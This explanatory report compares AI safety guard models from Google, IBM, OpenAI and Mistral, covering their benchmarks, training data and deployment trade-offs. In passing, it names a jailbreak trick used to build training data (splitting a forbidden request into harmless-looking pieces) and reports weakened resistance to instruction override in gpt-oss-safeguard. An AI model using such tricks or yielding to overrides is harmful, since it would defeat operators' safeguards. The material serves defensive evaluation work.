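ShieldGemma did much worse when a competitor tested it. In 2026 the French company Mistral tested ten guards on text for the launch of its own, and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma came last with an average F1 of 54.7%, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. Mistral had as much incentive to favour its own guard as Google had in 2024, but the gap between their results is a good reason for deployers to run their own tests.

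### ShieldGemma 2 and images

*Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) describes ShieldGemma 2, a guard model for images that Google announced alongside Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025. The model has 4 billion parameters and covers three categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore. It can check images that users upload to a chatbot or that an image generator produces. It uses the same scoring formula as the original ShieldGemma.

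To train the model in *ShieldGemma 2*, Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) generated about 10,000 images for each policy and added 120,000 real ones from the web. This time a Gemini model, rather than people, labelled the training images. Automatic labels are cheap and make it easy to train for a new policy, but a guard trained on Gemini's labels can also learn Gemini's mistakes.

On Google's own test of about 500 images per category, the new guard had the highest F1 in every category:

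| Category | ShieldGemma 2: precision / recall / F1 | Untrained Gemma 3 4B: F1 | GPT-4o mini: F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexually explicit | 87.6% / 89.7% / 88.6% | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| Dangerous | 95.6% / 91.9% / 93.7% | 84.2% | 91.0% |
| Violence and gore | 80.3% / 90.4% / 85.0% | 80.1% | 57.3% |

"Untrained" here means without guard training. The ordinary Gemma 3 model, given the policy in a prompt, came within 5 to 10 points of the specialised guard. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, caught nearly all the harmful pictures but also flagged many harmless ones.

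Between a third and two thirds of the test images were harmful, depending on the category. Judging by its figures, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged roughly 8% to 10% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 1% of the images on a service were gory, only about 8% of the model's gore flags would be correct. The model did worse on images from outside Google. Its F1 score for sexual content was 64.2% on UnsafeBench, a public image set that the team relabelled under its own policies, but the other models the team tested scored lower.

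Google's *ShieldGemma model card* says that the test data might not represent real use, and that the guard is "highly sensitive" to the wording of the policy and may be unpredictable when content is ambiguous or nuanced. Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues add that the guard cannot judge pictures that are harmful only because of the words printed on them, as in many hateful memes, or follow conversations that mix text and images.

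### No new version for Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, but there is no sign of a ShieldGemma built on it. In August 2026, Google's *ShieldGemma* page still listed only the two existing versions. Google has, however, used technology from Gemma 4 in another specialised model, EmbeddingGemma 2, which is designed for search and similar tasks.

Google has instead emphasised Gemma 4's own behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* documentation reports that, in tests without any safety filter, the models rarely broke Google's content policies and seldom refused harmless requests. These are again the developer's own results, and a deployer who wants a second layer has to rely on older guards. Google built its guards for English text and single images, while Gemma 4 supports more than 35 languages and can process video and, in some sizes, audio. Gemma 4 also has the permissive Apache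 2.0 licence, which The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) called a significant shift, but ShieldGemma users must still accept Google's own terms and list of prohibited uses.

Few people seem to use the image guard. Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card* on Hugging Face showed 3,346 downloads in one month in spring 2026, a small fraction of the figure for Llama Guard 4. But other developers have used the underlying Gemma models. NVIDIA trained its 2026 guard, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, from the same 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as ShieldGemma 2, and added a mode for policies that deployers write themselves.

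In guidance last updated in January 2026, Google advises deployers to use the first ShieldGemma for text and the second for images. It says the guard models may work for other harms, but that deployers should test this regularly. Its toolkit for developers also suggests that they build their own classifier.

Google also offers hosted alternatives to ShieldGemma. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* guide describes Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses for harmful content, malicious input and sensitive data, and works with models on other companies' clouds. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* describes using a small Gemini model as the filter, with instructions that the customer writes. These services cover more than ShieldGemma does, but the deployer can't run them on its own machines.

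### What the deployer has to add

ShieldGemma's standard rules cover much less than the MLCommons list that Llama Guard uses. They don't cover fraud, privacy, defamation or elections, and include no rule against attempts to hijack the main model with prompt injection. The text and image guards also cover different harms. A racist cartoon without words could pass both, because the text guard cannot process images and the image guard has no rule on hate.

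Google also trained the text guard to detect violence and obscenity, but reported no separate results for either category. The test data contained only 70 examples of violence and 40 of obscenity. A company with a chatbot for children would probably want to filter both, and would have to test for itself how well the guard detects them.

A deployer can write new rules into ShieldGemma's prompt. The best evidence that this works comes from OpenAI's moderation set, on which ShieldGemma still scored well when the team gave it OpenAI's definitions instead of Google's. But OpenAI's categories, such as hate and harassment, are close to the ones ShieldGemma had trained on. A homework company's rule against writing a pupil's whole essay would be much further away. Because ShieldGemma is so sensitive to wording, the company would have to test such a rule on labelled messages and test it again after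 each edit.

Each added rule also requires more computing and causes more false alarms. If the company used ten rules that each wrongly flagged 2% of harmless messages, and the errors were independent, it would block about 18% of harmless messages. To keep the total near 2%, it would have to hold each rule's false alarm rate to about 0.2%.

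## IBM's Granite Guardian

IBM, which sells software and services mainly to other businesses, built Granite Guardian to detect both harmful content and wrong answers, such as a polite reply that misstates a customer's refund terms. For many companies, wrong answers are the more likely problem. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma look for harmful content and would not flag that reply.

IBM released the first version, Granite Guardian 3.0, on 21 October 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*. It came in 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter sizes, both built on IBM's Granite 3.0 language models. The family uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which makes it easier to build on than Llama Guard or ShieldGemma.

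### The risk list

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) lists ten risks. Six apply to both user messages and replies: a general "harm" category, social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour and violence. A seventh, jailbreaking, applies only to user messages.

The other three are for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software looks up documents related to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. Companies use RAG to make chatbots answer from their own manuals or policies, but the model can still misread a document or add things that aren't in it. Granite Guardian checks three points where this can go wrong:

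- *Context relevance*: whether the retrieved text helps to answer the question. A passage on which agreements count as treaties does not help with "What is the history of treaty making?"
- *Groundedness*: whether the retrieved text supports the claims in the answer.
- *Answer relevance*: whether the answer addresses the question. If a user asks when the Australian football season originally began, "now begins in February" fails, even if it is true.

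The guard outputs "Yes" if the fault is present and "No" if it isn't. Like ShieldGemma, it gives a risk score based on the probabilities of the two words, but it first adds together the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes". If the model gives 40% to "Yes", 10% to "yes" and 40% to "No", the score is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, where ShieldGemma's formula would give 0.50.

### A groundedness check

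IBM's documentation works through an example about *Eat*, a film that Andy Warhol made in 1964:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Document | Jonas Mekas first showed the film on 16 July 1964 at the Washington Square Gallery. Mekas was born on 24 December 1922 |
| Chatbot's answer | Mekas first showed the film on 24 December 1922 at the Washington Square Gallery |
| Verdict | Yes, the answer is ungrounded |
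| Guard's reasoning | The document gives 16 July 1964 for the showing. The other date is Mekas's birthday |

Every name and date in the wrong answer also appears in the document, so a search for matching words would not have caught the error. The guard has to match each date to its event.

The groundedness check tests whether a document supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. An answer that accurately repeats a shop's outdated refund policy passes, and a correct answer drawn from the model's training should fail if the document doesn't support it.

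### Checking an agent's tool calls

An AI agent acts by writing *tool calls*, short structured requests that other programs carry out. At the launch of version 3.0, IBM's Kate Soule said the company planned to check these calls too, according to *IBM Unveils Granite 3.0 AI Models With Focus on Transparency and Safety*. Version 3.1 added the check two months later.

In IBM's example, a user asks for the first 15 comments on video 456789123. The tool takes the video's number under the name "aweme_id", but the agent sends it as "video_id", and the guard flags the call. This mistake could easily go unnoticed because the tool has a default video, and a program that ignored the unknown name might return comments on that video instead.

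Ordinary code can catch a wrong name with less compute by comparing the call with the tool's definition. The guard is more useful when a call has the right format but doesn't match the request, for example if the agent had asked for 20 comments instead of 15. The check doesn't cover whether the action is harmful, so a correctly written call that deletes a customer's records would pass if the user had asked for it.

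The latest version has a *balanced accuracy* of 0.79 on this task in IBM's tests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty calls that the guard flags and the share of correct calls that it passes, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the two error rates were equal and errors were independent from call to call, an agent that made ten correct calls in a row would have about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm. At that rate, a deployer could use the guard to pick out calls for a second check, but probably not to stop the agent automatically.

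### Training data

Like Meta, Padhi and colleagues took the first user messages from the Anthropic conversations that Meta and Google used, and paired them with newly generated replies. They sent 7,000 of these pairs to DataForce, a data-labelling company. Three people labelled each pair independently. The paper lists 18 annotators, all in the United States, with their education, ethnicity and region, which is more than Meta or Google disclosed about theirs.

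Next, the team ran an early version of the guard on unlabelled conversations and picked 1,000 pairs where its predictions were least certain. The annotators labelled these and about 2,000 synthetic pairs, bringing the human-labelled total to around 10,000. Agreement between annotators was lowest for jailbreaking, at 0.73 for user messages compared with 0.89 for unethical behaviour.

Language models wrote the synthetic data. It includes harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to smash a ball in tennis. The team made jailbreaks by having a model rewrite plainly harmful requests using 24 known tricks. One trick is to split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces and ask the chatbot to join them.

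For the RAG checks, the team started from public sets of questions with source documents and correct answers, then had a model write faulty versions. One document says that the American singer Peggy Seeger lived in Britain for more than 30 years and married James Henry Miller. The question is what nationality Miller's wife was:

| Type | Text |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | American |
| Ungrounded answer | British |
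| Irrelevant answer | She has lived in Britain for more than 30 years |
| Question that the document can't answer | What is the name of Peggy Seeger's father? |

This is an easy way to get subtle mistakes with known labels, but errors a model makes on request may differ from those it makes by accident.

### The reported scores

IBM ran all the tests in the paper itself. On a pool of public datasets of harmful and harmless text, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.871, the highest of the guards it compared:

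| Guard | AUC | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.871 | 0.758 | 73.5% | 78.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.782 | 0.674 | 74.7% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 0.723 | 62.7% | 85.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.710 | 60.7% | 85.7% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 0.438 | 29.5% | 84.9% |

IBM's comparison of Granite Guardian with ShieldGemma is unfair because IBM gave ShieldGemma only the rule on dangerous content, although the test sets also contain hate, harassment and sexual material. On OpenAI's moderation set, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma got an F1 of 0.234 in IBM's test and 0.821 in Google's. Google picked the best threshold after running its test, but most of the gap probably comes from the missing rules.

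Granite Guardian's lead over Llama Guard is more credible, but it depends on the test data. IBM says it favoured test sets unlike its training data, yet one of them, AegisSafetyTest, draws on the same Anthropic conversations as the training data. Granite Guardian's F1 there was 0.874, and no version of Llama Guard scored above 0.743. On OpenAI's moderation set, Llama Guard 3 led by 0.792 to 0.745. The shared source can't fully explain Granite Guardian's lead, because the first Llama Guard also trained on Anthropic's conversations and Granite Guardian also led on ToxicChat.

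At a false positive rate of about 10%, the 8-billion-parameter model caught 68% of the harmful text. Meta reported similar figures for Llama Guard 4 on its own English test, so a deployer can expect about the same rate of false alarms from either model.

For groundedness, the same model averaged an AUC of 0.854 over nine public datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. Among specialised checkers, MiniCheck scored 0.873 with 7 billion parameters and WeCheck scored 0.850 with 0.4 billion. Granite Guardian has the advantage of doing several jobs, but a company that only wanted to check its chatbot's answers against documents could get nearly the same result from WeCheck, which is a twentieth of the size.

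The paper has no scores for context relevance or answer relevance. Padhi and colleagues say they focused on harm and groundedness because standards for testing the other risks were still developing.

### Versions 3.1 to 4.1

IBM Research's documentation for the latest version, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, compares it with three earlier versions. The scores below are for the guards answering without written reasoning. The scores for groundedness and tool calls are balanced accuracy, measured on different datasets from those in the 2024 paper.

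| Version | Released | Main change | Harm (F1) | Groundedness | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.1 8B | December 2024 | Tool-call check | 0.79 | 0.709 | 0.64 |
| 3.2 5B | February 2025 | Smaller model, stated confidence | 0.78 | 0.665 | 0.61 |
| 3.3 8B | August 2025 | Optional reasoning | 0.81 | 0.761 | 0.74 |
| 4.1 8B | April 2026 | Better custom criteria | 0.79 | 0.760 | 0.79 |

(The date for 3.3 comes from LLM Reference's *Granite Guardian Models by IBM Research*.)

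For version 3.2, IBM removed redundant layers from the 8-billion-parameter model, which made it 1.4 times faster. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports no loss of accuracy. Later figures show almost no loss of accuracy on harm, but a clear drop on groundedness.

Version 3.3 can write out its reasoning before its verdict, as in the Warhol example. This helps a human reviewer see why the guard flagged something, but it hardly improves the verdicts. In version 4.1, reasoning raises the groundedness score from 0.760 to 0.764 and lowers the harm score from 0.79 to 0.78. IBM Research also warns that the written reasoning may not reflect how the guard reached its verdict.

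One of IBM's examples shows how little the reasoning can add. A user offers a US social security number, "123-1234-1245", and the guard correctly flags personal information. It writes six paragraphs of reasoning, including one meant to verify the earlier steps, but doesn't mention that the number has eleven digits and a real one has nine.

IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* presents version 4.1 as a direct replacement for 3.3, built on the newer Granite 4.1 8B. Its biggest improvement is in *custom criteria*, rules that deployers write in plain language. IBM tested these with requirements such as ending a response with a particular word. Version 3.3 already accepted custom criteria, but on responses with several requirements its balanced accuracy was 0.458, worse than guessing, compared with 0.844 for version 4.1. The ordinary Granite 4.1 model scored 0.569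 when given the same rules in a prompt, so most of the improvement came from the guard training.

This is better evidence on unfamiliar rules than Meta or Google offered, since their tests used categories close to the ones in training. But these rules are mostly about format. On a second test, with requirements such as every place in a list being in the US, version 4.1 scored 0.706 against human labels. The homework company's rule against writing a pupil's whole essay requires judgement, so the model would probably score closer to 0.706 on it. IBM advises deployers to test any custom rule.

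Deployers also have to word each rule carefully. The guard answers "yes" whenever a text meets the criterion, whether the criterion describes something good or bad. *GraniteGuardian*, a guide from the software company Mozilla.ai, treats every "yes" as a violation. A deployer who used the software it describes with the rule "the answer is polite" would block every polite answer.

IBM recommends the main models for monitoring and spot checks, where some delay is acceptable. It recommends a 38-million-parameter filter for hate, abuse and profanity when speed matters more. The main models were trained and tested only in English. They check one criterion per prompt, so checking a reply for harm, groundedness and relevance takes three runs.

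### IBM's reasons for releasing it

Padhi and colleagues say the release "aims to promote responsible AI development across the community", and that openness about guard models builds trust. Soule gave a more commercial reason, that IBM wants to offer companies a range of models. She also stressed that the guard works with any AI model, not just IBM's. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, the company releases the tools it uses itself in order to support responsible open-source AI.

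The guard is also part of what IBM sells. IBM's product page calls it "Built for enterprise compliance", and *watsonx Guardian*, another Mozilla.ai guide, describes a pay-per-use version hosted on IBM's watsonx platform. ITPro's *IBM just launched powerful new open source AI models* reports that IBM also gives business customers an indemnity against claims that Granite models on watsonx infringe intellectual property. The free guard therefore helps to advertise the paid service. IBM's marketing cites its places on GuardBench, an outside leaderboard, and its transparency ranking.

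IBM's commercial interest doesn't make the free version less useful. A deployer can download the full model and use it with a competitor's chatbot without paying IBM. The commercial interest may even have helped, because companies that pay for a guard expect updates. IBM released five versions in 18 months, and the last came out a year after Meta's and Google's most recent guards.

It may also have influenced what IBM improved. Between versions 3.1 and 4.1, scores rose for groundedness and tool calls, while the harm score stayed at 0.79. Version 4.1 can also pick the best of several answers to a maths or programming problem, and in IBM's tests it did this better than specialised models of up to 70 billion parameters. Businesses will pay for these capabilities. Harm detection may instead have had less room to improve, since disagreements over labels limit how high any guard can score.

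IBM has since released newer language models, but IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* mentions no new guard, and IBM's trust and safety page still offers Guardian 4.1.

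## OpenAI and Mistral: hosted moderation services and downloadable weights

Meta and Google publish the weights of their guard models, and IBM publishes weights and also rents out a hosted copy. OpenAI releases its guards in different ways. It runs a free moderation service on its own servers, has published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, and offers a detector of child-abuse images only to organisations it has vetted. Mistral, a French company, started with a hosted service and released open weights in 2026. The release method determines whose computers process a deployer's messages and who can change the guard or switch it off.

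### OpenAI's free moderation endpoint

OpenAI has offered developers a hosted moderation service since 2022. The homework company's software would send each pupil's message to an *endpoint*, an address on OpenAI's servers, and get back a score for each harm category, such as hate, violence or self-harm.

The service uses traditional classifiers. According to OpenAI, developers train such a classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled under a fixed policy, and it learns to separate safe examples from unsafe ones. The policy is not part of the classifier's input. The classifier is fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy means collecting new examples and retraining.

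Customers can set their own thresholds, and OpenAI made this easier in September 2024 with a new model, omni-moderation. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes it as built on GPT-4o, able to check images as well as text, and more accurate than its predecessor, especially in languages other than English. OpenAI also *calibrated* the scores, so that about 80% of messages that score 0.8 for violence should be violent. This can only hold for traffic similar to the data OpenAI calibrated on. On a homework service, where violent messages are rare, the true share would probably be lower.

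The quality of training data greatly affects such classifiers. OpenAI reports in *Omni moderation information for developers* that adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier version's area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

OpenAI's moderation service is still free, though OpenAI limits how many requests a customer can make. The service accepts images of up to 20 megabytes but doesn't classify audio. Developers can request moderation scores together with a model's answer, so they don't need a separate call.

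### gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as a research preview under the Apache 2.0 licence. It comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, both based on gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The deployer supplies a policy and a piece of text, and the model returns its reasoning and a label.

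OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI gave the model policies and content to label, and rewarded it when its labels matched the judgement of human experts. OpenAI wanted the model to learn to apply written policies in general, so that a deployer could change the rules by editing the policy.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to write that document. OpenAI prepared the guide with ROOST, a non-profit that develops open-source tools for online safety. They recommend four parts. For the homework company's rule against writing a pupil's whole essay, the policy might look like this:

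| Part | The company's text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Return 1 if the message breaks this policy and 0 if it doesn't. Return nothing else |
| Definitions | "Essay" means any piece of writing that the pupil will hand in for a mark |
| Criteria | 1: asks for a complete essay, or most of one. 0: asks for an outline, an explanation or comments on a draft |
| Examples | "Write me 800 words on Macbeth by tonight": 1. "Is my introduction too long?": 0 |

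In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the model can give reasonable answers with about 10,000. The guide advises against words such as "usually" and recommends stating which rule takes priority if two conflict. The deployer can request the number of the broken rule and a short reason instead of just a 0 or 1. In OpenAI's experience, requiring a reason makes the model apply the policy more carefully.

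The guide describes Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as having fixed policies, unlike gpt-oss-safeguard. This overstates the difference, because deployers can put new rules in the prompts of those two guards too. But neither Meta nor Google showed that its guard could handle a rule as unusual as the one about essays.

### How accurate it is

OpenAI's main test was a strict one. For each text, it gave the model several policies at once and counted the result as correct only if the labels for all of them were right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results, along with F1 scores on two public test sets:

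| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% accuracy can be used to rank the models in the table but not to compare them with other guards, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies per text. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that got 92.6% of the individual labels right would score 46.3%. With three policies, it would need only 77.4% for the same score.

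By that measure, the guard training added 14 points to the larger gpt-oss model and 11 to the smaller one, enough for both to score slightly higher than GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. On the public sets, the training added only 2 to 4 points, and GPT-5 did slightly better on ToxicChat. The smaller guard did as well as the larger one on both public sets, so most deployers would have little reason to use the larger one.

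OpenAI compared the gpt-oss-safeguard models only with its own models, and left out its moderation endpoint. Google's figures for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma allow a rough comparison, though the two companies used different policies. gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma have nearly the same score on OpenAI's moderation set, and gpt-oss-safeguard scores about ten points higher on ToxicChat.

The first of two limitations OpenAI acknowledges is that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a guard that needs only a written policy, so it may be worth training one for complex risks. The homework company has no such collection of examples for its essay rule, and the guard is a sensible place to start for a company in that position.

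The second limitation is that the reasoning takes time and computing power, which is a serious problem for a busy service. OpenAI doesn't run the method on everything either. The reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. At the start of a launch, OpenAI often sets strict policies and devotes a lot of computing power to Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some cases, it shows the user the answer before the check finishes and intervenes afterwards if the answer is unsafe.

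A deployer can save a lot of money by running a cheaper guard first. If that guard flags 20,880 of a million messages a day, as in the earlier example, gpt-oss-safeguard has to process only about one message every four seconds instead of about 12 per second. The first guard then needs high recall, even if that means many false alarms.

The written reasoning helps a moderator see which rule the model applied, but it isn't a reliable record. OpenAI did not train the models to keep their reasoning accurate or within policy, and warns that it can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the deployer's policy. The guard training also seems to have weakened the models' resistance to manipulation. In a test of whether a user's message could override the system's instructions, the smaller guard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the gpt-oss model it came from. OpenAI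 ran this test with the models acting as chatbots, which is not their intended use, but guards also process text from people who want to manipulate them.

### Ready-made policies for teenagers

A guard that relies on a written policy works well only if the policy is well written. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI released policies for services with teenage users, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which leads to gaps in protection or filters that block too much.

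The policies cover six areas: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. The dangerous activities policy allows news reports about a viral challenge that don't explain how to do it, and questions about why the challenge injures people. It prohibits text that encourages a teenager to try the challenge or makes it sound exciting, even without instructions.

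Common Sense Media, which assesses media and technology for families, advised on the policies, as did the organisation everyone.ai. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they don't include all of its internal rules. The announcement gives no figures on how accurately gpt-oss-safeguard applies them. All six policies deal with content, and none is devoted to suicide or self-harm. A teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot may not show in any single message, and everyone.ai has written a separate policy on such risks.

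The homework company could use the policies immediately and, because they are plain text, could also try them with a different reasoning model. They may be the most useful part of OpenAI's release for a small company, which is unlikely to employ anyone with experience writing rules on teenagers and diet advice.

OpenAI says it wants developers to have the tools and policies to deploy open models safely. Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *OpenAI's new safety tools*, reports a possible commercial motive too. Anthropic had been winning business customers partly because of its reputation for stronger safeguards, and the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated Anthropic's share of business use at 32%, compared with OpenAI's 25%. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nolan that the release had a pleasant sense of giving to the community and was probably also useful to small firms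 that couldn't train a guard model themselves.

### The child-abuse image classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its next guard, a hosted classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. Vetted organisations can use it for free through OpenAI's API, but nobody outside OpenAI can download it.

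Platforms mostly find known abuse images by *hash matching*, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. A new or AI-generated image has no fingerprint on file. OpenAI's classifier analyzes the picture itself and gives it a risk score, which human reviewers use to decide what to look at first. It has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting system for such material, helped OpenAI train and test the model on images from past cases.

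Business Standard reports that in early internal tests, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing system while finding about the same number of abusive ones. That would nearly double the share of flagged images that are abusive, which matches OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* describes the 48% as a cut in false flags alone, but such a cut would generally raise that share by less.

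In another test, on images from real services, reviewers confirmed 72% of the flagged images as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. If a team had been reviewing 1,000 images a day with the old system, it would now review 520 and, at that rate, confirm about 374 of them. Reducing unnecessary reviews matters more here than for most guards, because each one takes time that could go to a real case, and the work can harm reviewers' mental health.

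OpenAI also published how well the classifier works for different groups of children. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as Black, roughly two and a half times the rate for the next-worst group. This gap is not visible in the overall result, which was about the same number of abusive images for half the work.

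Rodriguez and colleagues call on OpenAI to investigate the causes but credit it for publishing the figures. Other makers of such classifiers publish no comparable documentation, so nobody can tell whether their tools do better. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* directs developers to classifiers from Google and from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, which could be compared with OpenAI's own.

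There are strong reasons not to publish the weights of this model. People who make or trade abuse images could use a private copy to learn what the classifier misses, and any weakness they found would affect every platform that relied on it. The weights also encode what such images look like, which could help someone produce them. A model trained on real cases may also retain traces of its training images, which would further violate the children in them. With a hosted service, OpenAI can at least choose who gets access and cut off anyone who misuses it.

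Publishing the weights would also bring fewer benefits than usual, because possessing these images is a crime in most countries and very few outsiders could lawfully test or improve the model. John Buckley, who leads OpenAI's public policy on child safety, said the company would not offer the tool to individual developers without training in reviewing such material, according to UA.News.

### Mistral's Shieldstral

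Mistral had run a hosted moderation service since late 2024, and on 4 August 2026 it published the weights of Shieldstral under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model has 3 billion parameters, checks text and images, and runs on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*.

Like gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral applies rules that the deployer writes, but it answers in a single token without written reasoning, while gpt-oss-safeguard may write hundreds of tokens. The prompt contains an instruction that sets the context and strictness, one yes-or-no question, and the content to check. For the homework company, the question could be "Does this message ask for a complete essay?" Shieldstral's score is calculated from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", with the same formula that Google used in its ShieldGemma tests.

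Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shieldstral* how they trained such a small model to follow unfamiliar rules. They took public safety datasets, whose categories conflict, and turned every label into a yes-or-no question. This gave them 45.2 million text examples, and they added 4.5 million with images. Many of these examples repeat the same content with a different question or wording, so there are far fewer distinct texts.

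They then had a language model write 4.4 million more examples to teach the difference between similar rules. The language model took a harmless text and rewrote it to break one rule but not a closely related one. In the paper's example, the new text suggests setting a house on fire while the people inside are asleep. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is about encouraging physical violence but "no" when it is about a neighbouring category, so a model that merely recognised alarming content would get the second one wrong.

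Calvi and colleagues measured what each step added, using categories that they had designed separately from the ones in training:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Public text and images | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Same, plus the generated pairs | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Blend of three models | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

Before training, the model never flagged anything. Training on public data alone left it reluctant to flag content, and it missed more than half of the violations. Training with the generated pairs fixed this but caused many false alarms. The final version blends the parameters of the two trained models with a small share of an ordinary Mistral chat model, which removed most of the false alarms but reduced recall somewhat.

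On a separate test of new rules, Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. That is a good result against a model nearly seven times its size that was using its highest reasoning setting. The two tied at 84.9% on ordinary text-safety benchmarks. On images, Shieldstral averaged 83.8%, six points ahead of the next guard.

But Mistral ran these tests itself, and language models wrote the examples in the test of new rules. Most of that test's categories are familiar kinds of harm, such as drug crimes or the publication of private details, with different names and boundaries, so a rule about essays would be a bigger change.

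The speed advantage also shrinks when a deployer has many rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a test of Shieldstral under the policy of the social network Bluesky. The policy has ten harm labels, so checking one post took ten calls, each with the full policy in the prompt. gpt-oss-safeguard can apply several policies in one call, though OpenAI reports a small but meaningful loss of accuracy when it does.

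### The closure of Perspective

Mistral's customers can keep Shieldstral for as long as they like, but Perspective, Google's service for spotting abusive comments, will shut down after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, confirms the date in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

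Perspective started in 2017 and was free throughout. Jigsaw (2021) reported that the service was processing 500 million requests a day by February 2021. The New York Times used it to sort comments for its moderators, and the Portuguese media company Cofina said it had cut the need for human moderation by 60%. Smaller users have fewer alternatives. One user wrote in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, that the API was basically the only toxicity tool the community had. Others suggested switching to a general language model.

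Researchers also depended on Perspective. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Some used it to measure abuse on social networks, and others to filter training data for language models or to grade the models' output. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat those measurements or Meta's 2023 comparison of Llama Guard with Perspective.

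Perspective's results had already become hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a changelog. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net drop of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, although the models had not changed. If a deployer used a fixed threshold, its filter could likewise have become much more lenient overnight without any change to its settings.

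Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a research field should build and govern its own measuring tools. To limit the damage, they have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. This preserves old results, but researchers can't use the dataset to score new comments, which they could have done with published weights.

### What a deployer gains and gives up

| | Hosted service | Downloadable weights |
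|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Messages go to the guard's maker | Messages can stay on the deployer's machines |
| Cost | Free or a fee per use, with no hardware to run | No fee for the model, but the deployer pays for computing and staff |
| Updating | The maker does it, sometimes without notice | The deployer decides when, if a newer version exists |
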